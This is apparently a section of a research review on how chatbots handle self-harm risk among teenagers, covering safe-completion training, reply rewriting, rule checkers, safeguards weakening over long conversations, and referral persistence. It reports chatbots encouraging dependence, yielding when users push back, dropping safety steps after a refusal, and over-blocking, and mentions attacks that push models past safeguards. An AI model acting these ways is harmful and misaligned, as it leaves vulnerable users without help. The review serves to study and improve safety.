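Tang and colleagues offer some evidence on how refusals feel to users. They surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. Users described shame, anger and a sense of losing a friend. One was chatting about getting older when the chatbot gave a medical disclaimer, and what had felt like a safe space then felt like surveillance. A professional warned that someone who already felt hopeless might conclude that "even the AI doesn't want to help me."

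The survey results were milder. Participants rated examples of refusals on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful, and the averages were close to the midpoint, at 3.64 for users and 4.07 for professionals. They also rated the long-term effects (4.07) more favourably than the short-term ones (3.49). One user who had been angry at the time later thought ChatGPT had been right to tell him to seek help. The evidence is limited because only 13 of the users had received such a refusal and all the users were adults. The examples came from news reports and Reddit discussions, which mostly describe bad experiences.

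The calculation can include the harm that a refusal does to a person at risk, R. Withholding is then the better choice when p × (H − R) is greater than (1 − p) × B. Even if R were half of H, which seems high, the illustrative threshold would rise only from 0.1% to 0.2%. The objection would defeat the rule only if refusing to give method information did nearly as much harm as giving it.

A refusal can harm the people it is meant to protect, but how much harm it does depends largely on how the chatbot words it and what the chatbot does next. Participants in the study by Tang and colleagues wanted chatbots to explain their limits early, ask a clarifying question before refusing, avoid blaming the user, and continue the conversation afterwards. A chatbot can do all of this without giving any information about self-harm methods. For example, it can use the answer to a clarifying question to choose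 the right kind of support, but it should not give details of methods in response to that answer.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work on safe replies that give reasons and offer alternatives. Its own method makes refusals more constructive without changing what the model refuses.

### Safe completion

OpenAI took a related approach when it introduced safe completion with GPT-5 in August 2025. This training is based on whether the reply is safe and useful, instead of whether the model correctly accepted or refused the request. Yuan and colleagues describe two stages. In the first, the model learns from example replies that give a full answer when a request poses no material risk, a general answer without practical detail when the subject needs restrictions, and a polite refusal with alternatives when even a partial answer would be unsafe.

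In the second stage, the model writes its own replies and other models grade each one for helpfulness, h, and safety, s, on scales from 0 to 1. The reward is the product of the two:

r = h × s

A seriously unsafe reply gets a safety score of 0 and no reward, however helpful it is. A bare refusal is safe, but if its helpfulness score is only 0.1, its reward is 0.1. A reply that withholds the same information and offers real support might get a reward of 0.8. These scores are illustrative, but the higher reward would encourage the model to learn the supportive reply. Training that only checks for a correct refusal would reward the two safe replies equally.

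OpenAI tested safe completion on about 9,000 prompts from real ChatGPT use. One test compared a model trained with safe completion to a version trained to refuse, with no other differences between them. The safe-completion version gave safer replies when the user's intent was unclear. On malicious requests, the two versions were similarly safe overall, but the safe-completion version's safe replies scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Human reviewers also compared the two versions' replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They judged 90% of the safe-completion version's replies safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained version. They found the safe-completion reply more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained reply more helpful 30% of the time. In a second test, GPT-5 Thinking gave safe replies 9 percentage points more often than the older,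 refusal-trained o3 when intent was unclear, although those two models differ in many other ways.

These tests covered illicit behaviour, erotic content, hate and sensitive personal information, but not self-harm, so the training method may not transfer directly. OpenAI says safe completion may mean giving a partial or high-level answer, but even partial information about self-harm methods could be dangerous to a suicidal teenager. The reward formula could also favour unsafe answers, since a very helpful reply with a minor violation (h = 0.9, s = 0.5) would earn 0.45, more than a safe but unhelpful refusal. For self-harm, graders would need to give a safety score of 0 to any reply containing information about methods.

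The rules that accompany the training also have to differ by subject. Under OpenAI's policy on illicit behaviour, the model should disengage when a user states a clear intent to cause harm, which would be the wrong response to a teenager who has disclosed suicidal thoughts. For self-harm, the company trains its models to acknowledge users' feelings and steer users towards help. GPT-5 already had safe-completion training when it did badly in CCDH's October 2025 test, which suggests the new method had not solved the problem.

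### Training a model to recover

A model's caution is concentrated in the first words of its reply. Recovery training tries to correct this by teaching the model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful reply. Qi and colleagues wrote 256 training examples, each containing a harmful request, a harmful reply and a refusal. Half of the time, the model was given up to 100 word fragments of the harmful reply and had to continue with the refusal. Otherwise, it had to refuse from the start, as in ordinary training. The researchers also included everyday requests paired with the model's original answers, so that it would remain useful for other tasks.

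Before this training, a Llama 2 chatbot continued a bad opening with harmful content in 42 to 57% of tests, depending on how long the opening was. Afterwards it did so in about 3 to 5%. It also failed less often against two other kinds of deliberate attack, although its failure rate was still as high as 19% in some tests. The training only slightly reduced the chatbot's general usefulness. In a standard comparison with a reference model, graders preferred the retrained chatbot's answers 49.5% of the time, compared with 51.8% before.

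If a reply starts out harmful and recovers halfway, a distressed teenager may already have seen some of the harmful text. To prevent this, a product would have to check the complete reply before showing it, which means a longer wait. The training examples also ended in a plain refusal. To be useful in a crisis, they would need to end by asking whether the teenager is safe and suggesting someone to contact. The experiment did not test whether a model can learn this as easily as it learns to refuse.

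### Rewriting unsafe or cold replies

A company can also leave the model as it is and correct its replies before the teenager reads them. An, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system that does this, *CR4T* (Critique-and-Revise-for-Teenagers). A classifier first assigns the user's message to one of five areas of risk, including one for self-harm and emotional distress. The chatbot then writes a reply, and other software checks whether the reply is unsafe or shuts the conversation down. Acceptable replies go through unchanged, and a language model rewrites the rest using instructions for the relevant area. For self-harm, it must remove information about methods, acknowledge the distress, encourage the teenager to seek support and, where appropriate, address immediate safety.

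The researchers put 513 prompts to four models and got 2,052 replies. Only 25 were unsafe, while 237 were refusals. *CR4T* turned 67.56% of these 262 replies into safe replies that did not refuse. For self-harm and emotional distress it succeeded with 21 of 29 (72.41%), but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 54% to 85%. The success rate ranged from 34% to 96% between models. Rewriting every reply, including the good ones, left more than twice as many refusals as rewriting only the flawed ones.

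The extra steps take time and computing power, and flawed replies go uncorrected if the software wrongly classifies them as acceptable. The classifier chose the right area of risk about 85% of the time. An and colleagues acknowledge that their safety software was not designed for adolescents and that they have not tried the system with real teenagers. They also tested only single exchanges.

Their measure of success is also an imperfect fit for self-harm. It treats refusals as failures, but a good reply to a request for method information refuses to give that information. A developer who only maximised this score might make replies less cold but also less clear in refusing to discuss methods. A better measure would check separately whether the reply withheld method information and whether it offered support.

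### Rules that clinicians write and software checks

*CR4T* still relies on a language model to interpret its instructions. Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026), in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, tried to leave less to interpretation. Two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology revised and finalised four rules:

- In a crisis, or in any conversation about self-harm, the reply must include 988 or 911.
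- If distress is moderate or worse, the reply must suggest a licensed professional.
- The reply must not give treatment instructions that should come from a prescriber.
- In conversations about self-harm or disordered eating, the reply must not endorse the behaviour or set numerical targets.

A language model answers fifteen factual questions about the user's message and the chatbot's reply, such as whether the reply contains a referral. A text search checks a sixteenth fact, whether 988 or 911 appears. Fixed rules then convert the sixteen facts into a decision to pass the reply, add a referral or replace the reply with a fallback message. The same facts always produce the same decision, and a developer can see which rule and facts produced it. The team used mathematical software to prove seven properties of the rules, and checked that each of the 393,216 valid combinations of facts leads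 to exactly one decision.

For comparison, the researchers gave the same rules to the same language model and asked it to judge replies directly. The two methods reached the same decision in only 104 of 294 conversations. The direct judge wrongly marked 55 of the 65 replies that already contained a crisis number as needing one added, an error that the text search makes impossible. But among cases where the clinicians' labels indicated no need for a crisis number, it raised a false alarm in 28.4%, compared with 48.1% for the rule-based system. Each method missed two of 13 real violations.

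The rule-based system also blocked too many replies. The researchers tested it on 500 borderline health prompts from a collection that measures excessive refusal. After the clinicians clarified the rules and the team reworded its factual questions, the share of blocked replies rose from 6% to 16%. Most of the increase came from the rewording, which led the language model to leave more facts undecided. The system treats an undecided fact as a sign of danger. Only 56 of the 500 replies passed unchanged, although most of the others only gained a referral. Each check took about 14 seconds, compared with four for the direct judge. Lyu and colleagues conclude that the system is not ready for public use.

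The threshold calculation suggests that a small chance of danger is reason enough to withhold method information, but not to block a whole reply that contains none. The rules are also too loose. None of the four is a general ban on method information, so a reply could satisfy them all and still include some. They don't require the chatbot to suggest a trusted adult either. Clinicians could add both requirements, and the software could recheck the revised rules within seconds. But the software would still depend on a language model to recognise from the text that a teenager is in danger.

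## How safeguards weaken in long conversations

Software that checks one reply at a time can miss problems that build up over a conversation. On 26 August 2025, the day the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his death, the company acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions." It wrote that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages might give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented.

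OpenAI's explanation was that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. Training sets the model's internal numbers, which stay the same throughout the conversation. But as the text the model is continuing changes, the training may have less effect on its replies.

### What changes as a chat grows

A chatbot bases each reply on the conversation so far, including the company's hidden instructions (the system prompt), the user's messages and its own earlier replies. Suppose the instructions are 300 words long and each exchange adds 250 words. After 60 exchanges, the instructions make up about 2% of the text. Models don't give every word equal weight, so the instructions may have more influence than that, but each reply now also depends on far more other text than it did at the start.

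The chatbot writes much of the text in a long conversation, and its earlier replies probably set a pattern for later ones, much as the opening words of a reply do for the rest of it. After thirty warm, accommodating replies, the most likely next reply is another accommodating one.

Warning signs also become scattered across a long conversation, and a chatbot that considers each remark separately will underestimate the risk. Suppose 1% of teenagers are at risk, and one teenager mentions five things over an evening, such as sleeping badly, leaving a team and losing touch with friends. If each is twice as common among teenagers at risk as among the others, any one of them raises the estimated risk to only about 2%, but all five together raise it to about 24%. The true figure would be lower, because this calculation treats the signs as independent and they often occur together.

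Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) uses the term "missed breadcrumbs" for scattered warning signs that chatbots overlook. Common Sense Media researchers and psychiatrists from Stanford's Brainstorm lab tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI on 13 mental health conditions, in both single messages and extended conversations. They used teen accounts for all except Claude, which is only open to adults. When a single message explicitly mentioned self-harm, the chatbots generally expressed concern, gave crisis resources and encouraged the user to tell a trusted adult. In longer conversations with less direct language, they often followed a side issue or treated a psychiatric symptom as purely physical. Claude was better than the others at connecting separate signs and maintaining its concern, but the testers still judged it unsafe for teenagers' mental health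 support.

The assessment describes examples and patterns but gives no failure rates, so it can't show how much worse the long conversations were. Those conversations were also less explicit, so the comparison can't separate the effect of length from the effect of explicitness.

The testers also saw chatbots drop a correct concern when the user disagreed. Language models tend to go along with the user, and they have more chances to do so in a long conversation. The *SAFE-Teen* tests found a related problem when teenagers push back against suggestions of help.

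### How small failure rates add up

Even a very reliable safeguard can fail at some point if a conversation gives it enough chances. Let q be the probability that a limit, such as withholding method information, holds during one turn. If the turns are independent, the probability that it holds through n turns is qⁿ. For a limit that holds 99% of the time, over 60 turns:

0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.55

So the limit would hold throughout only about 55% of such conversations. For it to hold throughout 99% of them, the safeguard would have to work on about 99.98% of turns, failing roughly once in 6,000.

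Real turns aren't independent, and this can make the result better or worse. Failures may be concentrated in certain conversations. Suppose the limit has a 10% chance of failing on each turn in one conversation out of ten, and never fails in the other nine. The average failure rate is still 1% per turn, but the limit now holds throughout about 90% of conversations. However, if the vulnerable tenth are the conversations with distressed teenagers, almost all of those would include a failure.

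A safeguard's failure rate may rise as a conversation continues. If it climbed steadily from 1% at the first turn to 3% at the sixtieth, the safeguard would hold throughout only about 30% of 60-turn conversations. A company that measured the rate in short tests and assumed it stayed constant would underestimate how often the safeguard fails in long conversations.

Finally, one bad reply may lead to others. This affects how much harm follows the first failure, but not the chance of reaching the sixtieth turn without one. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested for this effect and found it.

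The SIM-VAIL system has a language model play users with one of five psychological vulnerabilities, such as depression or a fear of abandonment. Each user also has one of six aims, such as seeking reassurance or depending emotionally on the chatbot. The researchers ran each of the 30 combinations three times with each of nine chatbots, producing 810 conversations of up to ten turns. Another model rated how concerning each reply was on a scale of 1 to 10.

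Ratings worsened as the conversations went on, and they worsened earlier and more sharply when the user sought to depend on the chatbot. However, some conversations stayed at low risk throughout, and in others the ratings worsened and then improved.

The researchers then found the first reply in a conversation that scored 7 or more, replaced it with a safer one, and continued both versions. The chatbot's next reply was less concerning in the corrected version. Over five further turns, the difference averaged about 0.4 points on a ten-point scale, with no clear sign of fading. That is a modest gain, but it came from changing a single message, and it suggests that catching the first bad reply can prevent some of the later ones.

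The simulated users were trying to provoke failures, so the rise in concerning replies reflects their pressure as well as the length of the conversation. The University of Oxford, which co-led the work, cautions that the results don't show how often such replies occur in ordinary use. The ratings are also partly subjective. When 27 clinicians rated a sample of replies, their ratings correlated at 0.49 with the automated ratings and only 0.41 with each other's.

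### Noticing suicidal thoughts after 200 turns

To separate the effect of length from that of pressure, researchers need to put the same statement at different points in a conversation. Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues (2026) did this in *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation*, using 400 statements, some of which expressed suicidal thoughts. They inserted each statement 0 to 200 speaker turns into five psychotherapy transcripts and three artificial ones. Forty-nine language models and eight clinicians then judged whether suicidal thoughts were present. The team registered its plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick a favourable analysis later.

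The study scored both groups with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of real cases found with the share of alarms that were correct. For example, finding 86% of the real cases and being right in 86% of the alarms gives a score of 0.86. The clinicians averaged 0.86 both at the start and after 200 turns. In every model family, the models' scores fell as conversations got longer. Larger and newer models did better, but their scores also fell.

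Even after this decline, eight of the nine proprietary models tested still scored higher than the clinicians at 200 turns, so a company could use one to look for risk late in a conversation. However, an average across statements doesn't show which cases a model missed, and a drop could matter a great deal if those cases had subtler signs of risk.

Twelve of the best models were then tested on conversations of up to 1,500 turns. Their scores depended on the content of the preceding conversation as well as its length, and deliberately adversarial material lowered them the most. So a long chat about homework may weaken detection less than a shorter one that steadily pushes the model away from its safeguards.

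Kalinich and colleagues asked the models only to look for suicidal thoughts. A chatbot helping with an essay has no such instruction, and it also has to respond well to what it detects. The scores are therefore a better guide to what a separate classifier could achieve than to how a chatbot would respond.

### From assistant to confidant

A chatbot can also fail by gradually taking on a role it can't fulfil, even if it notices every warning sign. It may start by answering questions, then comfort the user, and eventually become the only listener the user confides in. Each step can look kind, but a teenager who is told that the chatbot will always be there, or that it will keep a secret, has less reason to tell a person.

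Common Sense Media's testers saw chatbots switch between acting as an encyclopedia, a life coach and a friend. The chatbots often failed to leave those roles and firmly tell the teenager to get help from an adult. Many replies ended with a question that invited more conversation, sometimes after the chatbot had given crisis resources.

In *The Slow Drift of Support*, Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026) measured how soon a chatbot crosses this kind of boundary. They created 50 simulated patients and had each talk to three models, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-3, for up to 20 turns. In one version the patient followed a fixed course from everyday worries to more difficult subjects, and in the other the patient adapted to each reply. A conversation ended as soon as the model crossed a boundary, for example by promising that the user would definitely be fine, acting as the user's therapist,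 or presenting itself as the user's main source of support.

The models crossed a boundary in 87.3% of the fixed conversations and 88% of the adaptive ones. They first did so at turn 9.21 on average in the fixed conversations and at turn 4.64 in the adaptive ones. A user in acute distress who keeps pressing for certainty may therefore get a model to cross a boundary within a few minutes.

The timing of the breaches also suggests that the risk rose as conversations went on. If the chance of a breach had been the same at every turn, and the same share of conversations had ended in one, the average first breach in the fixed version would have come at about turn 7, but it came later. The subject matter was designed to get harder, though, so length alone may not be the cause.

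These percentages don't measure serious harm. About half of the breaches were false promises of certainty, 20.5% involved taking on a professional's role, and 12.1% involved encouraging dependence or exclusivity. Replies that condoned self-harm were less frequent. GPT-5.2 both simulated the patients and judged the replies, although the researchers checked a sample of conversations by hand. Breaches were more common in Chinese than in English, so a safeguard that works in one language may be weaker in another.

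### Products that begin as a friend

Companion apps offer an AI character for an ongoing relationship, and present it as a confidant from the first message. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compared two of these apps, Character.AI and Replika, with four general-purpose chatbots. Most of the team works for Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency. A language model played six users who had suicidal thoughts or had begun to plan suicide, including a teenage boy and a teenage girl. The study collected 960 conversations of 20 turns each through the products' public interfaces, so the results reflect what users would encounter, including any protections the companies add to the model.

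A second model marked each reply for nine kinds of harmful behaviour, such as confirming hopeless beliefs or discouraging contact with other people. Liao and colleagues classed a conversation as high in harm if it contained at least five instances of these behaviours. The three Character.AI characters they tested reached that level in 85.0 to 92.5% of conversations, and a character presented as a therapist had the highest rate. Replika's rate was 76.7%. Among general-purpose chatbots, the rates were 82.5% for Grok 4.3, 35.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 16.7% for GPT-5.5 and 10.0% for Claude Sonnet 5.

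The companion apps could sound supportive. With users who had suicidal thoughts but no plan, they listened without judgement about 60% as often as the general-purpose chatbots. But they gave crisis referrals only 5.4% of the time, compared with 82.9% for the general-purpose chatbots. A teenager can therefore have a supportive conversation without being told whom to contact for help.

Chatbots could recognise a crisis and still give a harmful reply. Grok recognised the risk in 85.0% of its conversations, and its rate of high harm was similar. Across the general-purpose chatbots, better recognition was associated with only slightly fewer harmful replies. Improving detection will help only if developers also change how the chatbot responds once it detects a risk.

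The study has no short conversations for comparison, so it doesn't show that these products got worse as conversations got longer. Six experts largely agreed with its definitions of harmful behaviour, but that doesn't show how accurately the automated judge applied them. A moderate amount of judging error couldn't explain the gap between 92.5% and 10.0%, but smaller gaps, such as the one between GPT-5.5 and Claude, are less certain.

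Chinese-language tests also suggest that a user's relationship with a chatbot can weaken its safeguards. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces *QH-Bench*, a set of 715 single-message tests and 100 four-turn conversations based on Chinese teenagers' lives, and reports results for 13 models that anyone can download. The model with the best overall score on the conversations still gave partly or clearly risky help in 60% of those where the user relied on a relationship built up over earlier turns. A different model did best on single messages.

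That 60% is six conversations out of ten, and only one of the ten was in the mental health category. The others covered subjects such as privacy, money and schoolwork. The result is weak evidence about self-harm, but it suggests that a growing relationship with a user can make a model respond less cautiously on many subjects.

### What has improved since August 2025

OpenAI has reported progress several times, including in October 2025, when it said its updated model was more than 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. How often a user would encounter a failure depends on whether the 95% refers to whole conversations or individual replies. If it refers to conversations, one in twenty goes wrong. If it refers to replies, and turns are independent, only about 36% of 20-turn conversations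 would be free of failures.

In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* reported a 50% improvement in safe responses about suicide and self-harm in long conversations. The company did not publish the underlying rates. A rise from 40% to 60% and a rise from 60% to 90% are both improvements of 50%, but the first would leave 40% of responses unsafe and the second 10%. OpenAI chose difficult cases for the test, and it describes recognising risk that emerges over time as a long-term challenge. In August 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* added the company's first dedicated tests for users under 18, along with mental health tests in which simulated users put pressure on the model.

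Independent tests support part of this account. In the SIM-VAIL study, newer models generally behaved better than older ones from the same company. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average rating for concerning behaviour, 1.02, followed by GPT-5 at 3.02. One Claude model played the users and another judged the replies, which might have favoured Claude, so the researchers repeated Sonnet 4.5's test with GPT-5 in both roles. Sonnet 4.5's rating rose to 1.9 but remained the lowest.

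Grok was the exception. Grok 4 did worse than Grok 3 and had the worst rating of the nine chatbots, and Grok 4.3 was still among the most harmful products in Liao and colleagues' later study. Newer models therefore improve only where a company prioritizes safety. The companion apps show how much the product built around a model may matter too.

Even the safer products, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, each produced at least one harmful reply in nearly half of their 20-turn conversations, though few of those conversations contained five or more. GPT-5.5 had a lower high-harm rate when the user had begun to plan (10.0%) than when the user only had suicidal thoughts (23.3%). Claude, by contrast, fully recognised the risk in every conversation about suicidal thoughts but in only 76.7% of those about planning. The judge may have been stricter when the danger was more explicit, which could explain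 part of these differences.

### Re-checking the whole conversation

If a model follows its instructions less closely as a chat grows, the product can repeat them. Kalinich and colleagues restated the instructions after long stretches of conversation, which recovered a median of 89% of the lost performance in the therapy transcripts but only 38% after adversarial material. Reminders therefore seem well suited to long, sad conversations in which the model gradually drifts, and less suited to those in which a user is trying to get around the safeguards.

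A stronger version would run a separate classifier over the entire conversation at intervals, perhaps every ten turns. It would consider the scattered signs together and would not have to continue the chatbot's friendly tone. This would take more time and computing power, and it would produce more false alarms because each check is another chance for error. If each check wrongly flagged 1% of safe conversations and the checks were independent, six checks would wrongly flag about 6% of them. The first response to an alarm should therefore be mild, such as asking how the user is doing and offering a referral.

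Periodic checks leave gaps, so a product would also need to correct individual replies, as *CR4T* does. Weilnhammer and colleagues suggest rewriting replies at the first signs of escalation, and an experiment in which they replaced replies gives this some support.

### Carrying a risk flag forward

Detecting a sensitive message does little good if the result doesn't affect later replies. When OpenAI began testing a system that sent sensitive conversations to a more careful model in September 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said it worked "on a per-message basis" and that each switch was temporary (quoted in Willison, 2025). With a system like that, a teenager who mentions suicidal thoughts and then asks about homework could be talking to the ordinary model again.

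With a risk flag, the chatbot would keep taking a teenager's earlier disclosure into account. It would begin each later turn with a higher estimate of the risk and so withhold method information more readily, even if the teenager changed the subject or gave a harmless reason for asking. It could still help with algebra in its usual tone, while staying strict about method information and asking again later how the teenager is.

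OpenAI now does something similar across separate chats. When a conversation raises a serious safety concern, a model writes short factual notes, called safety summaries, that ChatGPT can use in later conversations. OpenAI reports that, in tests spanning several conversations, safe responses about suicide and self-harm improved by 39% on GPT-5.5 Instant. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. In everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries.

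The lower score for accuracy matters because an error in a summary can affect later conversations. A teenager who wrote a sad story, or asked on behalf of a friend, might find the chatbot oddly cautious for days without knowing why. Someone who has recovered may not want to be reminded of a past crisis. OpenAI reduces these problems by keeping the summaries only for a limited time and using them only for serious safety concerns. It would also help if the chatbot could explain its caution when asked.

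### Breaks that lead to a person

ChatGPT suggests a break during very long sessions. That is probably enough for most users, but a suicidal teenager who closes the app at two in the morning may be left alone. Suggesting a break is safer when the chatbot also directs the user to another person. It might write, "We've been talking for a long time, and tonight sounds really hard. Who could you sit with or text for the next half hour? If nobody comes to mind, you can call or text 988 now, and a person will answer."

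Common Sense Media recommends that once a chatbot detects a mental health concern, it should give crisis resources, urge the teenager to contact a trusted adult, and then end the conversation or redirect it firmly to human support. It also advises against follow-up questions because they keep the teenager talking to the chatbot. However, users told Tang and colleagues that an abrupt end to the conversation can feel like rejection.

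The two positions differ less if the chatbot continues the conversation only to bring in another person. It could ask "Who is at home right now?", which helps to end the chat with someone present, rather than "Would you like to talk more about this?", which prolongs it. In August 2025 OpenAI was exploring one-click messages to friends or family with suggested wording, so that a distressed teenager would not have to work out how to begin.

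Nobody has to wait for the software to suggest a break. If a late-night chat keeps getting darker, texting someone "can you call me?" or showing them the screen is enough of a start.

These remedies still need testing with real people. The evaluations of long conversations relied on adult testers, simulated users or prepared text, so they could measure whether a chatbot gave a referral but not whether a teenager then contacted anyone.

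## Suggesting a parent or another person, and what happens when a teenager declines

A referral helps only if the teenager acts on it, and many people in distress don't at first. Van der Burgt reports in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* that about 3,800 people a month take an anonymous test for suicidal thoughts on the Dutch helpline's website. Some 70% of them score high, but fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline. People with more severe symptoms also tend to be less willing to seek help, which psychologists call help negation. Some users are therefore likely to decline a chatbot's first suggestion, so its next reply is important.

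### Ten refusals in a row

In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) measured persistence, the number of times a chatbot keeps recommending outside help after the user has declined it. In September 2026 they ran 2,550 scripted conversations, 150 with each of 17 chatbots from eight companies. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts at one of three levels of severity, declined outside help up to ten times, and then moved to a harmless subject. The researchers counted any recommendation of a therapist, a crisis line, a friend or just being near other people as a referral.

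The chatbots referred the user to outside help in every conversation, and in 99.7% of conversations they did so in the first reply. Nearly all these referrals named a specific resource, and 72.6% of first replies also asked about the user's safety. The chatbots differed widely in how long they kept recommending help after the user first refused it. Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94 refusals and Claude Opus 5.5 through an average of 0.01. The average across all conversations was about 3.5. Eight of the 17 chatbots stopped after a single refusal in at least half of their conversations. The companies' flagship models were among both the most and the least persistent.

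Persistence alone is a poor guide to the quality of a chatbot's replies, as the table shows for a selection of chatbots. The first two columns of figures are percentages of conversations, and the other three are percentages of replies sent while the user was declining help.

| Chatbot | Still referring after ten refusals | Referred again after the change of subject | Asked about safety | Advised distance from means | Asked what stood in the way |
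|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.3% | 99.3% | 2.0% | 3.8% | 2.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.0% | 89.3% | 97.0% | 97.3% | 1.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 20.7% | 54.7% | 99.2% | 83.2% | 0.0% |
| ChatGPT's default model | 0.0% | 34.0% | 98.4% | 66.1% | 0.8% |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.0% | 8.0% | 79.9% | 4.2% | 12.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0% | 76.0% | 100.0% | 28.9% | 0.0% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash kept repeating its referral but rarely asked whether the user was safe. Claude Opus 5.5 asked about safety every time but almost never recommended anyone else while the user was declining. It returned to the referral in 76% of conversations once the subject had changed, so its persistence score of nearly zero understates how often it brought the referral up again. GPT-5.6 Luna came closest to doing everything, but it hardly ever asked why the user didn't want help.

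Of the 8,818 replies that urged the user to seek outside help, only 173 (2.0%) asked what made seeking help difficult. Chatbots that stopped suggesting outside help sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support, with a rank correlation of −0.80 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). This result is less certain than the persistence scores because other language models that marked a sample of the same replies agreed less about whether chatbots presented themselves this way than about the other behaviours.

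The chatbots adjusted only a little to the severity of the disclosure. They persisted through an average of 4.27 refusals when users stated an intent to act, compared with 3.01 when users expressed only a passive wish not to be alive. Severity had a clearer effect after the subject changed, when 68.4% of the conversations about intent included a new referral, compared with 40.0% of those about a passive wish.

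Nepal and colleagues tested two consecutive versions of five of the chatbots, and the newer version persisted less in every case. The largest declines were in OpenAI's two model lines, where persistence fell by about half. It fell only slightly for Gemini Flash, and was already close to zero for the Claude models. The reason for the change can't be determined from the study. Developers may be trying to avoid the repeated crisis messages that some users experience as rejection, but if so, they seem to have reduced referrals without improving how the chatbots respond to refusal.

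The scripted user had no stated age, history or circumstances, so the results don't show how a chatbot would treat someone it knew to be 15. Nepal and colleagues also used a developer service without system prompts, and the consumer apps may behave differently. The user declined in the same words whatever the chatbot had just asked, so a thoughtful question could not change the answer. A reply that only asked what made telling someone hard, without directing the user to anyone, could even count as giving up.

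### When the user is a teenager

The tests by Mock and colleagues did give the user an age, from 13 to 17. At certain points in their 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots, such as when the chatbot suggested outside help, the researchers copied the conversation and gave the teenager a different response in each copy. The teenager might accept help in one copy and decline it in another. Since the copies were identical up to that point, a consistent difference between them should come from the teenager's response.

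The overall failure rates in these tests, 43.3% without the teen-aware prompt and 24.9% with it, count both harmful assistance and missed responses. Some of the 22 criteria prohibit actions, such as helping a teenager to self-harm or to hide it, while others require them, such as recognising indirect risk, or checking for injury and suicidal intent after recent self-harm. The high failure rates for indirect risk (52%) and for self-harm (close to 75%) measure missed responses, so they don't mean that the chatbots gave out method information.

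Even where the teen-aware prompt reduced failures, it left many replies only partly adequate. On emotional dependence, failures fell from 54% to 15%, but partly adequate replies rose from 42% to 67%, and those that fully met the criterion rose only from about 4% to 18%.

Without the prompt, chatbots did worse when the teenager declined outside help. Failures on emotional dependence were 17.6 percentage points more common than when the teenager accepted, and 17 of the 18 chatbots failed more often. With the prompt, the difference was only 1.6 points. Across all the criteria, the failure rate without the prompt was 19.9% when the teenager accepted help and 23.7% when the teenager declined. With the prompt, the rates were 12.7% and 12.9%. These rates are lower than the overall figures, probably because each version of a scenario was counted separately.

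A few paragraphs of instructions therefore removed most of the effect of a teenager's refusal. The chatbots in the study by Nepal and colleagues had no such instructions, so some of them might keep suggesting human help for longer in a product whose prompt accounts for teenage users, though neither study tested this.

The prompt was less effective when a teenager pushed back against a limit, such as the chatbot's refusal to make a diagnosis. Pushing back raised the failure rate on mental health diagnosis by 11.8 percentage points without the prompt and 9.9 points with it. For advice about medication, the increases were 9.7 and 7.7 points. The prompt was more effective for help with substance misuse, where it reduced the increase from 11.9 points to 4.0.

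The chatbots' saved reasoning helps to explain these failures. In 6% of cases, the chatbot recognized the risk but decided to skip or delay a required step, usually because the teenager had already refused, and 68% of the resulting replies failed. One chatbot's reasoning was "Doesn't want to push counseling immediately since user already declined it." Accepting a refusal is polite in most conversations, and chatbots have presumably learned to do it from many examples, but with a suicidal teenager it can mean that the chatbot stops looking for help after one attempt.

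The saved reasoning also suggests why chatbots struggle with indirect risk. At the start of a conversation, the chatbots treated a warning sign as a safety concern in 69% of cases. In 30% they mentioned the detail without connecting it to any danger, and in 1% they left it out. The first share rose to 89% once the teenager had disclosed the matter fully. The chatbots seem to have noticed most of the relevant details but misjudged what they meant. A language model classified the reasoning, so the percentages are approximate.

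### How long to keep trying

Nepal and colleagues conclude that nobody yet knows how persistent a chatbot should be, and laws that require chatbots to refer users to crisis services don't specify what should happen after a refusal. The clinicians who worked with Mock and colleagues agreed that when a teenager is in immediate danger, the chatbot should point them to emergency services or a crisis line in its next reply and keep encouraging help for as long as the danger lasts. The clinicians found it harder to agree on less urgent cases, where asking about risk can introduce worries the teenager didn't have.

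A simple calculation shows why both persistence and the content of the replies matter. Suppose that after each suggestion there is a probability *a* that the teenager accepts and a probability *b* that they leave the chat. If the chatbot continues until one of these happens, the probability that the teenager accepts is:

a ÷ (a + b)

If a teenager has a 5% chance of accepting each suggestion and a 10% chance of leaving after it, a chatbot that tries once succeeds 5% of the time, and one that keeps trying until the teenager accepts or leaves succeeds 33% of the time. If better replies raised the chance of accepting to 10% and cut the chance of leaving to 5%, the persistent chatbot would succeed 67% of the time. These numbers are invented, and in reality the tenth identical message would probably work less well than the first. Still, a developer who counts only referrals would miss this kind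 of improvement.

### The evidence for involving adults

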